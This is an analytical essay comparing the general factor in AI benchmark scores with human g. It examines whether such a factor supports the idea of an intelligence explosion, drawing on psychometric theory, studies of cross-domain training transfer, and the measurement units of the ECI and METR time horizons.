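Van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others develop. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, which in turn make memory more efficient. Their model adapts an equation that biologists use for species that benefit each other:

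dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of one ability, aᵢ sets how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the level it would reach on its own. Mᵢⱼ is the amount of help it gets from ability j, and the sum covers all the other abilities. When growth stops, the equation reduces to

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from every other ability.

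In one simulation, 1,000 people each had 16 abilities with unrelated limits, and every M was 0.05. With an average limit of 3, the average ability rises to 3/(1 − 15 × 0.05) = 12. The formula also implies that any two abilities correlate at about 0.51, and the simulated correlations were close to 0.5. A one-factor model fitted the results well. When the researchers made abilities help each other more within four groups than between them, they found four group factors and a general factor above them, much like the human hierarchy.

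In this model, two people can have equally high general scores for different reasons. One may have started with unusually high limits for memory and the other for language, and in each case the advantage spread to other abilities. We would therefore fail to find one biological quantity that both people have more of.

The evidence for mutualism from childhood is mixed. Test scores from the first three years of life barely predict scores at 18, while scores at 11 predict them well. Mutualism explains this, because starting levels have no effect on final levels in the model, but infant tests may also measure different things. If abilities correlate because they strengthen each other, g should also become stronger as children grow. Gignac tested this in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013), using data from 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The general factor strengthened only slightly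 up to about age 10, and much or all of the increase seemed to come from differences in the number of tests each age group took. Gignac concluded that the data did not confirm mutualism, but noted important limitations.

### Attention as a bottleneck

Process overlap theory explains g by how people fail on tests. Kovacs and Conway (2019) argue that most tests require both a specific skill, such as handling words or shapes, and executive processes, which keep attention on the task and hold a goal in mind. Different tests require different executive processes, and no single process is necessary for all of them.

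In the theory's mathematical version, strength in one spatial process can make up for weakness in another, but it can't make up for weak executive processes. The chance of solving a problem is therefore a product:

P(correct) = P(executive part) × P(specific part)

Someone who succeeds at the executive part half the time can't score above 50% on any such test, however good they are with words or shapes.

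The formula also implies that g is stronger among less able people. Suppose verbal and spatial skill are unrelated, and people succeed at the specific part of each test 70% of the time on average. They succeed at the executive part 50% of the time on average in one group and 80% in another. If each of these rates varies across people with a standard deviation of 10 points, the verbal and spatial scores correlate at about 0.65 in the weaker group and 0.43 in the stronger one.

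Human data show the same tendency, which psychologists call ability differentiation. Kovacs and Conway also cite evidence that people's worst performance on a task predicts g better than their best performance does, as expected if g reflects failures. The theory also made a new prediction. Differentiation should be stronger in working memory, which requires people to store and process information at once, than in simple short-term memory. A later study by Kovacs, Conway and a colleague supported this prediction.

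This evidence favors process overlap theory over simple sampling, but the theory does not yet specify which processes form the bottleneck or how they are related. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, whose authors include Kovacs and Conway, acknowledges that the theory's original version treated the executive system as a "black box".

None of these mechanisms has to exist in language models. Thomson's is the easiest to apply to them, since benchmarks could plausibly draw on overlapping skills. The others would need separate evidence, for example that training a model on one skill helps it learn others, or that lapses in something like attention cause failures in many subjects.

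### Populations of people and of models

People are separate members of one species and inherit a similar brain design, whereas many AI models begin as edited copies of other models. Ilić and Gignac describe a range from new designs trained from scratch, through merged models and fine-tuned models (existing models given some further training), to plain copies, with no agreed point at which a model becomes a new individual.

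Closely related models make a sample less informative than its size suggests. If 600 models came from 20 families of 30, and family membership accounted for 80% of the variance in each score, the correlations between tests would be about as uncertain as with 31 unrelated models. Relatedness does not necessarily make the correlations larger. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results from samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models as they removed more near-copies, but the remaining models could still come from a few families.

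Developers build each leading model to improve on earlier ones, so, as Krakauer points out, the models are not independent draws from a population. On Krakauer's 0-to-100 scale of general factor scores, Llama 2 70B Chat scores 0, GPT-4 scores 58 and o1-preview scores 100. Llama 2 70B Chat came out in July 2023 and o1-preview in September 2024, so the whole scale covers little more than a year of progress.

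A human sample with a comparable spread would mix young children with adults. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.5 among people of the same age. If we add people of other ages until age contributes as much variance to each score as everything else does, the correlation rises to (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. With ten such tests, the first component's share of total variance would rise from 55% to about 78%, even though the correlation between tests at any given age would still be 0.5.

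Release dates can't explain every strong general factor, however. Krakauer still found one after removing the time trend. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, half the models had been on the leaderboard for less than 147 days, though they varied greatly in size.

The test-taker is also harder to define for AI than for humans. A person usually takes an intelligence test without notes or a calculator, but many models now work with search engines and code interpreters. Krakauer compares testing such a model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. Allowing tools could change which benchmarks correlate, since a model that is bad at arithmetic can use a program to do it.

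### Is the general factor really stronger in models?

Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests of AI models, well above the usual human figure of 0.45 to 0.50, but the human and model tests differed in breadth and precision. Similar tests correlate more strongly in people too. The verbal tests in the widely used Wechsler intelligence scales, for example, correlate with one another at 0.55 to 0.60, so the narrow range of the model tests probably accounts for part of the gap.

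Measurement error accounts for more of the difference. A test's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that does not come from measurement error. If two tests are equally reliable, dividing their correlation by their reliability estimates what the correlation would be without error. The median reliability of the 12 model tests was 0.97, partly because many had hundreds of questions and models don't get tired. The Wechsler manual gives an average of 0.88 for its tests, but Ilić and Gignac think 0.75 to 0.80 is more realistic.

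| Tests | Observed correlation | Estimate without measurement error |
|---|---|---|
| Model benchmarks | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Wechsler verbal tests, reliability 0.88 | 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.63 to 0.68 |
| Wechsler verbal tests, reliability 0.75 | 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.73 to 0.80 |

Ilić and Gignac considered the narrow range of tests and the longer tests separately, and concluded that neither fully explained the gap. The two together might explain it, so this comparison doesn't establish that abilities are more closely linked in models than in people.

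### Is it the same factor?

Two general factors could be equally strong and still measure different things. In people, g is almost indistinguishable from fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on knowledge or practised skills. Ilić and Gignac's battery had no good test of fluid reasoning. Its strongest indicator of the general factor was a set of mathematics questions, which partly resembles the human pattern, since arithmetic is also among the best indicators of g in several human batteries.

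People who do well on Raven's matrices, a set of visual puzzles, also tend to do well on vocabulary tests, and both tests have high loadings on g. But in Haznitrama and colleagues' very small sample of models, scores on the image version of Raven's matrices barely correlated with scores on ordinary benchmarks.

Human g is also practically identical across sufficiently diverse test batteries, according to Kovacs and Conway, but the factor in AI may be less stable. In Krakauer's analysis of five benchmarks, the programming test HumanEval had a loading of about 0.95 on the first component. When Krakauer added MMLU-Pro, a harder test of knowledge, HumanEval's loading fell to about 0.39. Only nine models had scores on all six benchmarks, so the drop could be an accident of the sample, but it is a reason not to assume that every AI battery measures the same general factor.

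A high score therefore supports different conclusions about people and models. If someone does well on a written exam, we can usually assume that they can also see, move around a room and remember what happened last week, because nearly everyone can. A general factor doesn't need to account for these abilities, since people in a typical sample hardly differ in whether they have them. A model may do well on the same exam without any visual input or long-term memory. Ilić and Gignac also note that language models sometimes make errors that people of relatively low ability would easily avoid. Developers have since added some of the missing functions to many models, but a high score on text benchmarks doesn't show which ones a particular model has.

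### Achievement or intelligence?

Human intelligence tests often include learned material such as vocabulary and arithmetic, and most of the measures in Spearman's 1904 study were school examinations. But tests of fluid reasoning use unfamiliar problems so that specific knowledge helps as little as possible. AI benchmarks, by contrast, are public targets for developers. Krakauer describes a feedback loop in which researchers design benchmarks around what models can do and developers then improve their models on those benchmarks.

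For this reason, Gignac and Szodorai argued in 2024 that language models may show "artificial achievement" rather than intelligence. Their definition of artificial intelligence requires the ability to complete novel tasks, and a task isn't novel to a system that has trained on close variants of it. They were willing to call a general factor in AI "artificial general intelligence" if it met their other conditions. Ilić and Gignac used "artificial general ability" instead. They left open whether the models show achievement or intelligence, although Krakauer summarises them as having decided in favour of achievement.

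A general factor in AI test scores can't show whether a model has a general ability that extends to new tasks, because broad training could also produce such a factor. The evidence has to come from tasks that are new to the model.

The psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed such a test in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Experts on human intelligence would write a new set of IQ tests for a computer. At the easier level, programmers could add data and algorithms to help it with the tests. At the harder level, they could add nothing, and the computer would have to organise the information itself. Only a system that passed the harder level would count as truly intelligent.

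Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models have met the harder challenge to some extent, because researchers know not to train models on the benchmarks used to evaluate them. That reading of benchmark scores seems too generous. Developers can leave out the exact questions and still train on many similar ones, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found can raise scores considerably. Success on a truly unfamiliar problem would be much better evidence, and a model could achieve it even if practice had inflated its benchmark scores.

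When predicting what a model can do, the distinction matters mainly for tasks unlike anything in its training. A model that learned to write good software from millions of examples can still write it, but that doesn't guarantee it will do equally well in a field without such examples.

### What survives of the analogy

A general factor can predict scores on new tests whether or not it corresponds to a real ability. Kovacs and Conway regard g as an index like socioeconomic status, which summarises a person's income, education and occupation without causing them. They still consider it useful for predicting important life outcomes. Similarly, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that a model's existing benchmark scores help predict its results on other benchmarks.

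If an eleventh test also draws at random on half of the pool of independent elements, one earlier test predicts 25% of the variance in its scores, while the average of all ten predicts about 45%. Even the total of each person's pool would predict only 50%, so the average does nearly as well as any general measure could.

Now suppose the new test requires skills that none of the first ten tests used, so half of its elements come from outside the pool. The average of the ten scores then predicts only about 11% of the variance in the new test's scores. Text benchmarks could similarly be poor predictors of a model's performance on a very different kind of work, however large their general factor is.

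## Does a common cause of differences give a single way to improve?

Getting from a general factor to an intelligence explosion takes several steps:

1. AI models' scores on different benchmarks share a general factor.
2. That factor reflects one cause.
3. Raising the cause in a system raises all of its abilities.
4. An AI can raise the cause in itself or in a successor.
5. Therefore, an AI can raise all of its abilities, including its skill at building AI, by changing one thing.

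The evidence for a general factor is good, at least on benchmarks that consist mostly of text. It is much less certain that the factor has one cause, since model size, release date, training text and developers' priorities could all contribute. Even if one cause explained why systems that score higher on some tests tend to score higher on others, it might not be something a developer, or an AI, could change to raise a system's abilities. A change that does raise them might also have nothing to do with the cause of the existing differences.

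### Five benchmarks and one cause

Suppose five benchmarks test coding, mathematics, science, law and translation, and a model's score on each is

score = 0.9 × compute + noise

Compute here is the logarithm of training compute, standardised across models. The noise is independent for each benchmark and represents everything else that affects the score, such as how much code the training data contain. Its variance is 0.19, so each score has a variance of 0.81 + 0.19 = 1. Any two scores correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the first principal component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.81)/5, or about 85%, of total variance. The general factor is very strong, and we know that compute is its only cause.

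If a developer adds coding data to one model's training without changing the compute, its coding score might rise by one standard deviation while the other four scores stay the same. The model's score on the first component would still rise by about 0.22 standard deviations, because coding is one of the five scores that go into it. A model can therefore score higher on the general factor without having more of the factor's cause. If every developer added coding data with the same effect, all the coding scores would rise equally and the correlations would not change, so a researcher could not learn from the correlations alone that coding data help.

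We know that more compute raises all five scores in this example from the equation, not from the correlations. Spending on each subject separately could produce the same correlations, as in the earlier example of developers' budgets. In that case, no single change to a model would raise all five scores.

There can also be a single way to improve without a general factor. If we test only models trained with the same compute, only the independent noise varies between them. The correlations fall to zero and each component accounts for 20% of total variance, so there is no general factor. Giving any of these models ten times as much compute would still raise all five of its scores. Even if compute varies a tenth as much as before, the scores correlate at only 0.04 and the first component accounts for 23% of total variance.

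A strong general factor is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for there to be a single way to improve AI capabilities. The factor depends on how the models in the sample happen to differ, which doesn't determine what would happen if someone changed a model.

### Differences between people and changes within one

The same problem arises with human g, because nearly all the evidence for it comes from comparing people with one another. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden accept that differences in g between people could cause differences in their test scores, but they deny that this makes g a cause of what happens inside any one person. For example, a factor model supports the claim that a less intelligent person in Einstein's place would have done worse on an IQ test, but not the claim that Einstein himself would have done worse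 if he had been less intelligent.

Borsboom and colleagues then imagine Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He sees the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries some rules, remembers Fibonacci and writes 13. This account includes perception, memory and insight, but no additional step for intelligence. Two equally intelligent people might also fail the same problem for different reasons, one because he forgets a series of patterns and the other because he has trouble imagining rotations.

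Platform shoes would let Einstein reach a higher shelf, just as a taller person could, so differences in height between people are equivalent to changes in one person's height. Borsboom and colleagues argue that nobody has shown this equivalence for intelligence. They cite simulations by the psychologist Peter Molenaar and others in which each individual's scores over time had their own structure, with one factor for some, two for others, and so on. When the researchers compared the individuals at a single point in time, a model with one or two factors fitted very well, even when most individuals had a different structure.

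Weinberger objected in 2015 that a cause in a population must also be a cause in some part of it, and ultimately in some individual. On this view, if differences in g cause differences in test scores, then changing John's g should change John's scores. Borsboom replied in *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015) that the factor model is compatible with treating a position on a factor as only a position relative to other people. On that reading, a g score of 1 means that 84% of the population is below John. His score would fall to 0 if the population's average rose by one standard deviation, even if John had not changed. Borsboom does not find this a sensible way to think about intelligence.

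An AI model's general factor score depends on which other models are in the sample, so it falls as developers release stronger ones. An intelligence explosion requires systems to become more able in absolute terms, which a relative score doesn't measure.

Molenaar argued more generally in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004) that patterns between individuals match patterns within them only if the system is ergodic. As Borsboom and Haslbeck explain in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (2024), ergodicity implies that individuals show no trend over time and that the same process governs all of them. An AI that keeps improving itself shows a trend by definition, and models built by different methods may not share a process either.

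Differences between people can even show the opposite pattern from changes within one person. People who type faster usually make fewer mistakes, because good typists are both fast and accurate, but forcing someone to type faster leads to more mistakes. Comparisons between people can still help identify causes. Borsboom and Haslbeck point out that the evidence that smoking causes cancer came largely from such comparisons. A general factor can likewise suggest where to look for a single way to improve AI systems, but someone has to check that changing the supposed cause has the expected effect.

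### The same people on a hundred days

*Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020) compares the two patterns in human abilities. Over about six months, 101 adults aged 20 to 31 did the same nine tasks in a laboratory on roughly 100 days. The tasks covered perceptual speed, working memory, and episodic memory, such as recalling lists of words. The researchers calculated how each person's nine scores rose and fell together from day to day. For every participant, this pattern differed from the pattern between people by more than chance would explain.

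The researchers also averaged the patterns and fitted a general factor above the three abilities. Its loadings were:

| | Perceptual speed | Episodic memory | Working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between people | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Within people | 0.55 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Within people, longer-term trends removed | −0.06 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Schmiedek and colleagues conclude that g is much less prominent within people than between them. These averages support that conclusion only after longer-term trends are removed. Before that, the loadings within people were at least as high as those between people. The individual patterns support the conclusion better. If all nine tasks have equal weights on a person's first component, the weights add up to 3. The average total was 2.93 between people, 2.08 within people, and 1.06 within people after trends were removed.

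The trends probably reflect practice. Participants practised every task, so their scores could rise together over the six months even if no single underlying ability was improving. AI developers could produce the same pattern by working on every benchmark at once.

The researchers used relations found by comparing people to predict how far one person's score on a task would be above or below its recent trend on a given day. These predictions were usually no better than guessing the person's average. But daily fluctuations may come from things like motivation, so they are not a good guide to lasting gains in ability.

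### What has raised human test scores?

Average scores on intelligence tests have risen over the decades, a trend called the Flynn effect. If a rise in g were the only cause, each test's gain would be proportional to its loading on g. An increase of half a standard deviation in g would raise scores by 0.4 standard deviations on a test with a loading of 0.8, but by only 0.2 on a test with a loading of 0.4.

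Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, tested a broader version of this idea. Measurement invariance requires that people with the same underlying abilities have the same expected scores, whichever generation they belong to. The researchers compared Dutch results on an adult intelligence test from 1967 and 1999, an aptitude test from 1984 and 1995, and a children's test from 1982 and 1993. They also re-analysed data from two earlier studies. Measurement invariance did not hold, so increases in underlying abilities cannot fully explain the gains in scores. The bias affected only some subtests, however, so underlying abilities may also have risen.

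Researchers could run the same check on successive generations of AI models. In the example with five benchmarks, all the loadings are equal, so a generation of models that improved only at coding would clearly fail it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models gained far more on school mathematics than on MMLU at equal compute, which suggests that real models might fail it too.

Schooling is closer to a practical way of improving ability, because governments can decide how much of it people get. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) used data on 1,091 people who took an intelligence test at age 11 and ten varied cognitive tests at age 70. It compared statistical models in which education raised test scores through the general factor, g, with models in which education affected particular skills directly. The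 results favoured direct effects on particular skills, with no effect through g. However, this was not an experiment, and people who stayed in school longer may have differed from the others in ways the test at age 11 did not capture.

The meta-analysis *How much does education improve intelligence?* provides stronger evidence that schooling itself raises scores. It combined 142 estimates from 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people. Some of the studies used changes in compulsory schooling laws or age cutoffs for starting school, which make some children attend for longer regardless of their ability. An extra year of education raised scores by about 1 to 5 IQ points, with gains in every broad category of ability the studies covered.

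The two results are compatible because schools teach many subjects. Requiring another year of school raises many different scores, but it may do so by improving many skills separately. A single intervention can therefore have broad effects without acting on a general ability.

### Training on one subject and testing on others

Language models allow a more direct test than people do. Researchers can train a model on one subject, then see whether it has improved at others. Most of the recent experiments use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that earn a reward, usually for being correct.

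*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) tested reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and questions about tables. Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when the training problems came from other domains. They improved much less at logic, simulation and tables unless they trained on those domains directly. The paper attributes this difference to pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, which covers mathematics, code and science more thoroughly. Reinforcement learning on other subjects can then help a model use what it learned in pretraining.

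Within mathematics and programming, the gains from other domains were also clear on easier tests, such as MATH500 and HumanEval, but considerably smaller on harder ones, such as AIME24's competition problems. This fits the paper's explanation, since hard problems may require skills that a model hasn't yet learned.

A newer study, *When Domains Interact* (2026), found a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. Training on any one of mathematics, science, logic or puzzles improved the model's performance in mathematics. Its performance in science improved somewhat with training on other subjects, but its performance in logic and puzzles improved mainly with training on data from those same subjects.

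Logic training helped mathematics here, but mathematics training did little for logic. A correlation between the two scores can't show this difference because it is the same in both directions. Two abilities could be strongly correlated across models even if training one had no effect on the other.

Training on one subject can also make a model worse at another. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), mathematics training improved puzzle performance but often reduced coding performance. The puzzle gain seems to conflict with the result for Qwen3-4B-Base, though "puzzles" covers many different tasks. Coding training improved an instruction-tuned model's scores on most other tests. A base model's scores were more likely to fall, partly because the model picked up the rigid format of the coding data, which made its answers to other questions harder to extract. Some of the lower scores therefore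 reflect bad formatting rather than lost ability.

How training in one subject affects other abilities depends on the training method as well as the subject. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics also improved on other reasoning tasks and on tasks that need little reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning often made models worse at tasks that need little reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on 47,000 mathematics examples had the best balance of results across tasks. Reinforcement learning changed the models' internal representations less than supervised fine-tuning did, and altered the probabilities of only a few relevant words or word fragments.

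Some of the apparent breadth of reinforcement learning's gains may come from repairing damage done by supervised fine-tuning, or from causing less damage in the first place, rather than from raising a general ability. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) tracked models throughout supervised fine-tuning and found that their reasoning on unfamiliar kinds of problems first improved, then got worse. Reinforcement learning mostly restored what the later stages of fine-tuning had damaged, and could do so only within limits. Burnell and colleagues' older finding that instruction-tuned models reasoned better but were worse at language modelling is another sign that later training does not move every ability in the same direction.

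Training on one subject often helps with others, but the benefit is too uneven to look like the effect of raising a single ability. These experiments used fairly small models and narrow training data. Leading developers train much larger models on many subjects, and that training may transfer better.

An AI could still improve itself broadly by working on each ability separately, but getting better in one area would not guarantee that it got better at building AI.

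### Is pretraining the lever?

A defender of the argument could reply that these experiments intervened too late, because they all began with a finished base model. Pretraining a larger model on more text improves nearly everything at once, including skills such as law and translation that nobody has to target in advance.

This is a good reply, and the evidence for it is better than a correlation across unrelated models. Ruan and colleagues compared models from the same family, which usually differ mainly in scale, and found that the general score rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Comparing two sizes of the same model is fairly close to changing only one system's compute.

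However, more compute improves a wide range of capabilities only when the training data are broad. Training AlphaGo on ten times as many games of Go would not have taught it law. Epoch AI likewise expects that developers can keep raising scores on all the benchmarks as long as they have the right data and enough compute to use them. It quotes the writer Steve Newman, who asks how far developers can get by putting "an insane number of things in distribution", meaning within the range of tasks that the training data cover. Pretraining resembles schooling in its breadth, since the text includes lessons in thousands of subjects.

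Compute also differs from intelligence in the way that height differs from g, because it has a unit that makes sense for a single model. A developer can change it directly. But compute is an input to training, not an ability of the finished model, so a system that became more intelligent would not automatically have more chips.

One could instead say that larger models are better at learning from text, and reasonably call this ability their intelligence. But developers increase this ability by buying more compute or finding better training methods, and an AI would have to do the same. Intelligence would then be a result of more compute or better methods, and it would drive further growth only if it helped the AI get more of either.

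Growth depends heavily on whether abler models speed up further improvement. In Ruan and colleagues' formula, S = θ log C + ν, a model's general score S rises by θ log 2 each time training compute C doubles. If investors pay for compute to double every year, whatever the models can do, S rises by that amount every year. Every ability that depends on S improves, but the growth is only linear (p = 0) because abler models do nothing to speed it up.

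Now suppose that more capable models make compute grow faster, perhaps by earning more money or designing better chips. If the percentage growth rate of compute is proportional to S, S grows exponentially (p = 1). If it is proportional to S², S grows hyperbolically (p = 2). The general factor could be equally strong in all three cases, because it depends on how models differ from one another, not on what makes compute grow.

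## Can general capability be measured in equal units?

Calling growth linear, exponential or hyperbolic assumes that the growing quantity is measured in equal units. Computing can be measured this way, because each calculation counts equally. Benchmark scores can rank AI models, but it is much less clear that a ten-point gain always represents the same increase in capability.

### Rankings, intervals and ratios

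An ordinal scale only puts things in order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, because the gap between first and second can be any size. On an interval scale, equal differences in number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is an interval scale, because warming from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase as from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is only the freezing point of water. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, which makes it a ratio scale, so 200 K is twice as hot as 100 K.

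| Scale | Changes that lose no information | A claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keep the order | This model is better than the last one |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | Progress is speeding up |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Capability doubles every year |

To tell whether progress is speeding up, we have to compare the sizes of gains, which a ranking doesn't show. Estimating the growth exponent p also requires a true zero. A score that goes 1, 2, 4, 8 doubles every year. Adding 100 to each value gives 101, 102, 104, 108, which still speeds up but grows by less than 4% a year.

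With only a ranking, even an infinite explosion can turn into steady progress. Suppose a measure of capability, A, follows

A = 1/(1 − t)

where t is time in years. This is hyperbolic growth with p = 2, and A becomes infinite after exactly one year. Now define another measure, B = 1 − 1/A. Whenever A rises, B rises too, so both measures rank any set of systems identically. But 1/A equals 1 − t, so B is simply t.

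| Time (years) | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 |

A forecaster who saw only the first six months and plotted A would expect it to become infinite within the next six. Another who plotted B would extend a straight line past the end of the year and expect nothing unusual then. Both curves fit the past perfectly, so choosing between the forecasts requires a reason, beyond the ranking, to think that equal steps on one of the scales are equal steps in capability.

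### How the ECI gets its units

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early models all fail it and later ones all pass. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to join many benchmarks into one long scale. They use the same logistic curve that Sharma and colleagues fitted to single exam questions, but apply it to whole benchmarks:

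score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The data were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all these scores. The fit can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take.

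The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of similar difficulty make a benchmark very sensitive, but only over a narrow range of capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty on the current index. For a model's score to go from 20% to 80%, its ECI must rise by about 13 points on the puzzles of ARC-AGI, but by about 35 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

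Solving the equation for the gap between capability and difficulty gives

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a score of 27% puts a model about one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, because ln(0.27/0.73) is about −1. A score of 88% puts another model about two units above it, because ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2, so the two models are about three units apart.

These units depend on the choice of curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which gives the same improvements different sizes. The table gives each improvement's size relative to the improvement from 27% to 50%.

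| Improvement in score | Logistic curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% to 88% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 88% to 98% | 1.9 | 0.4 |

The logistic curve and the straight line fit the benchmark data about equally well. They explained 86.4% and 86.8% of the variance in scores, respectively, and performed similarly in cross-validation. The choice of curve matters less for the index as a whole than the table suggests, because a model that scores 98% on an easy benchmark usually has a middling score on a harder one, where the two curves nearly agree.

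A more serious problem is that even a perfect fit would not settle the units. Take the logistic equation and define A = e^C and H = e^D. The equation becomes

score / (1 − score) = (A/H)^α

C and A predict exactly the same score for each model on each benchmark, so we couldn't determine from any benchmark result which is the true measure of capability. But if C rises in a straight line, A grows exponentially.

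A gain of 14 ECI points multiplies a model's odds of success by about 19 on ARC-AGI and by about 3 on WeirdML, because the two benchmarks have different slopes. A's resemblance to these odds, which are real ratios, is a possible reason to prefer it, but there is no single answer to how many times better the model has become.

The ECI also has no true zero. Ho and colleagues set the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old language test, which gave GPT-5 a score of 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81. Epoch AI now sets GPT-5 at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. GPT-5 therefore scores 46% higher on the original scale and 15% higher on the current one. Because the percentage depends on where the zero is placed, it doesn't measure how much more capable GPT-5 is.

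### Why time horizons grow exponentially

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a more familiar unit, human working time. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in 50% of attempts.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, points out that METR's calculation is nearly the same as the ECI's. If h is the model's time horizon and L is the time a person needs for a task, then

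P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(ln h − ln L)))

The logarithm of the time horizon, h, takes the place of capability, and the logarithm of the task's length takes the place of difficulty. When ln h rises steadily, h grows exponentially, which is why the ECI looks like a straight line on a graph while time horizons curve upwards.

The two measures also agree in practice. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with known horizons to find a formula connecting them:

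time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon. The best models gained 0.55 units a year on the scale, which corresponds to the horizon growing 7.6-fold a year, or doubling about every four months.

Exponential growth in time horizons is still an empirical finding rather than a result of how METR defined them, since models might have failed at long tasks for reasons unrelated to their benchmark scores. Lewis's explanation is that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty. Someone who knows the multiplication tables can answer 7 times 8 instantly but could need weeks of study to answer a question from a doctoral exam. A steady gain in the difficulty a model can handle would then produce exponential growth in its time horizon.

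A task's length also depends on who does it. On tasks taken from METR's own code, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it had hired to set the times. If everyone in the timing group had taken twice as long, every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. The growth rate is therefore more trustworthy than any horizon's length in hours.

However, hours give strange results as a measure of general capability. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719 minutes. By this measure, the gain of 426 minutes between the two versions is larger than all earlier progress combined. On the ECI, Opus 4.6 is 5 points ahead of Opus 4.5, about a fifth of the roughly 24 points between Opus 4.5 and the original GPT-4.

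Lewis notes that these estimates are very uncertain for the strongest models. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

### Epoch AI's case for its index

Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It accepts that a score means nothing on its own and that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the ECI. But it treats a change in the trend's slope as a sign that progress has sped up or slowed down.

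The index is stable. When Ho and colleagues left out random sets of benchmarks 100 times, the best models' median rate of improvement was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with the full set. Using a different benchmark to fix the scale also made little difference. They found only a small, statistically insignificant advantage on benchmarks whose results major developers had published, so selective reporting probably doesn't distort the scores much. But all these checks use the logistic curve, so they can't show that the index's units are equal.

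Epoch AI's appeal to impressiveness allows a rough test of the units. On an extended version of the scale, GPT-4 was about 0.6 units ahead of GPT-3, and GPT-5 was about 1.0 units ahead of GPT-4. Yet GPT-4 impressed many people more than GPT-5 did. Ho and colleagues suggest that the early scores are unreliable, or that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later jump less striking. Lewis thinks the mismatch needs no explanation, because the intervals are products of the statistical model and need not match anyone's impressions. Either way, the comparison gives little support to the claim that the scale is linear in impressiveness.

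### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved at 0.35 units a year until the spring of 2024 and at 0.69 afterwards, or 1.95 times as fast. This was just short of the doubling they had chosen as their threshold. In simulated data with no acceleration, their method still reported one 38% of the time on average.

A more thorough analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), covers the ECI, METR's time horizon, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data, from a single straight line to a hyperbola, and checked how well they predicted the following months. On the first three measures, a pair of straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and a flatter one for the rest. Reasoning models jumped ahead and then improved about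 two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't establish the form of the growth.

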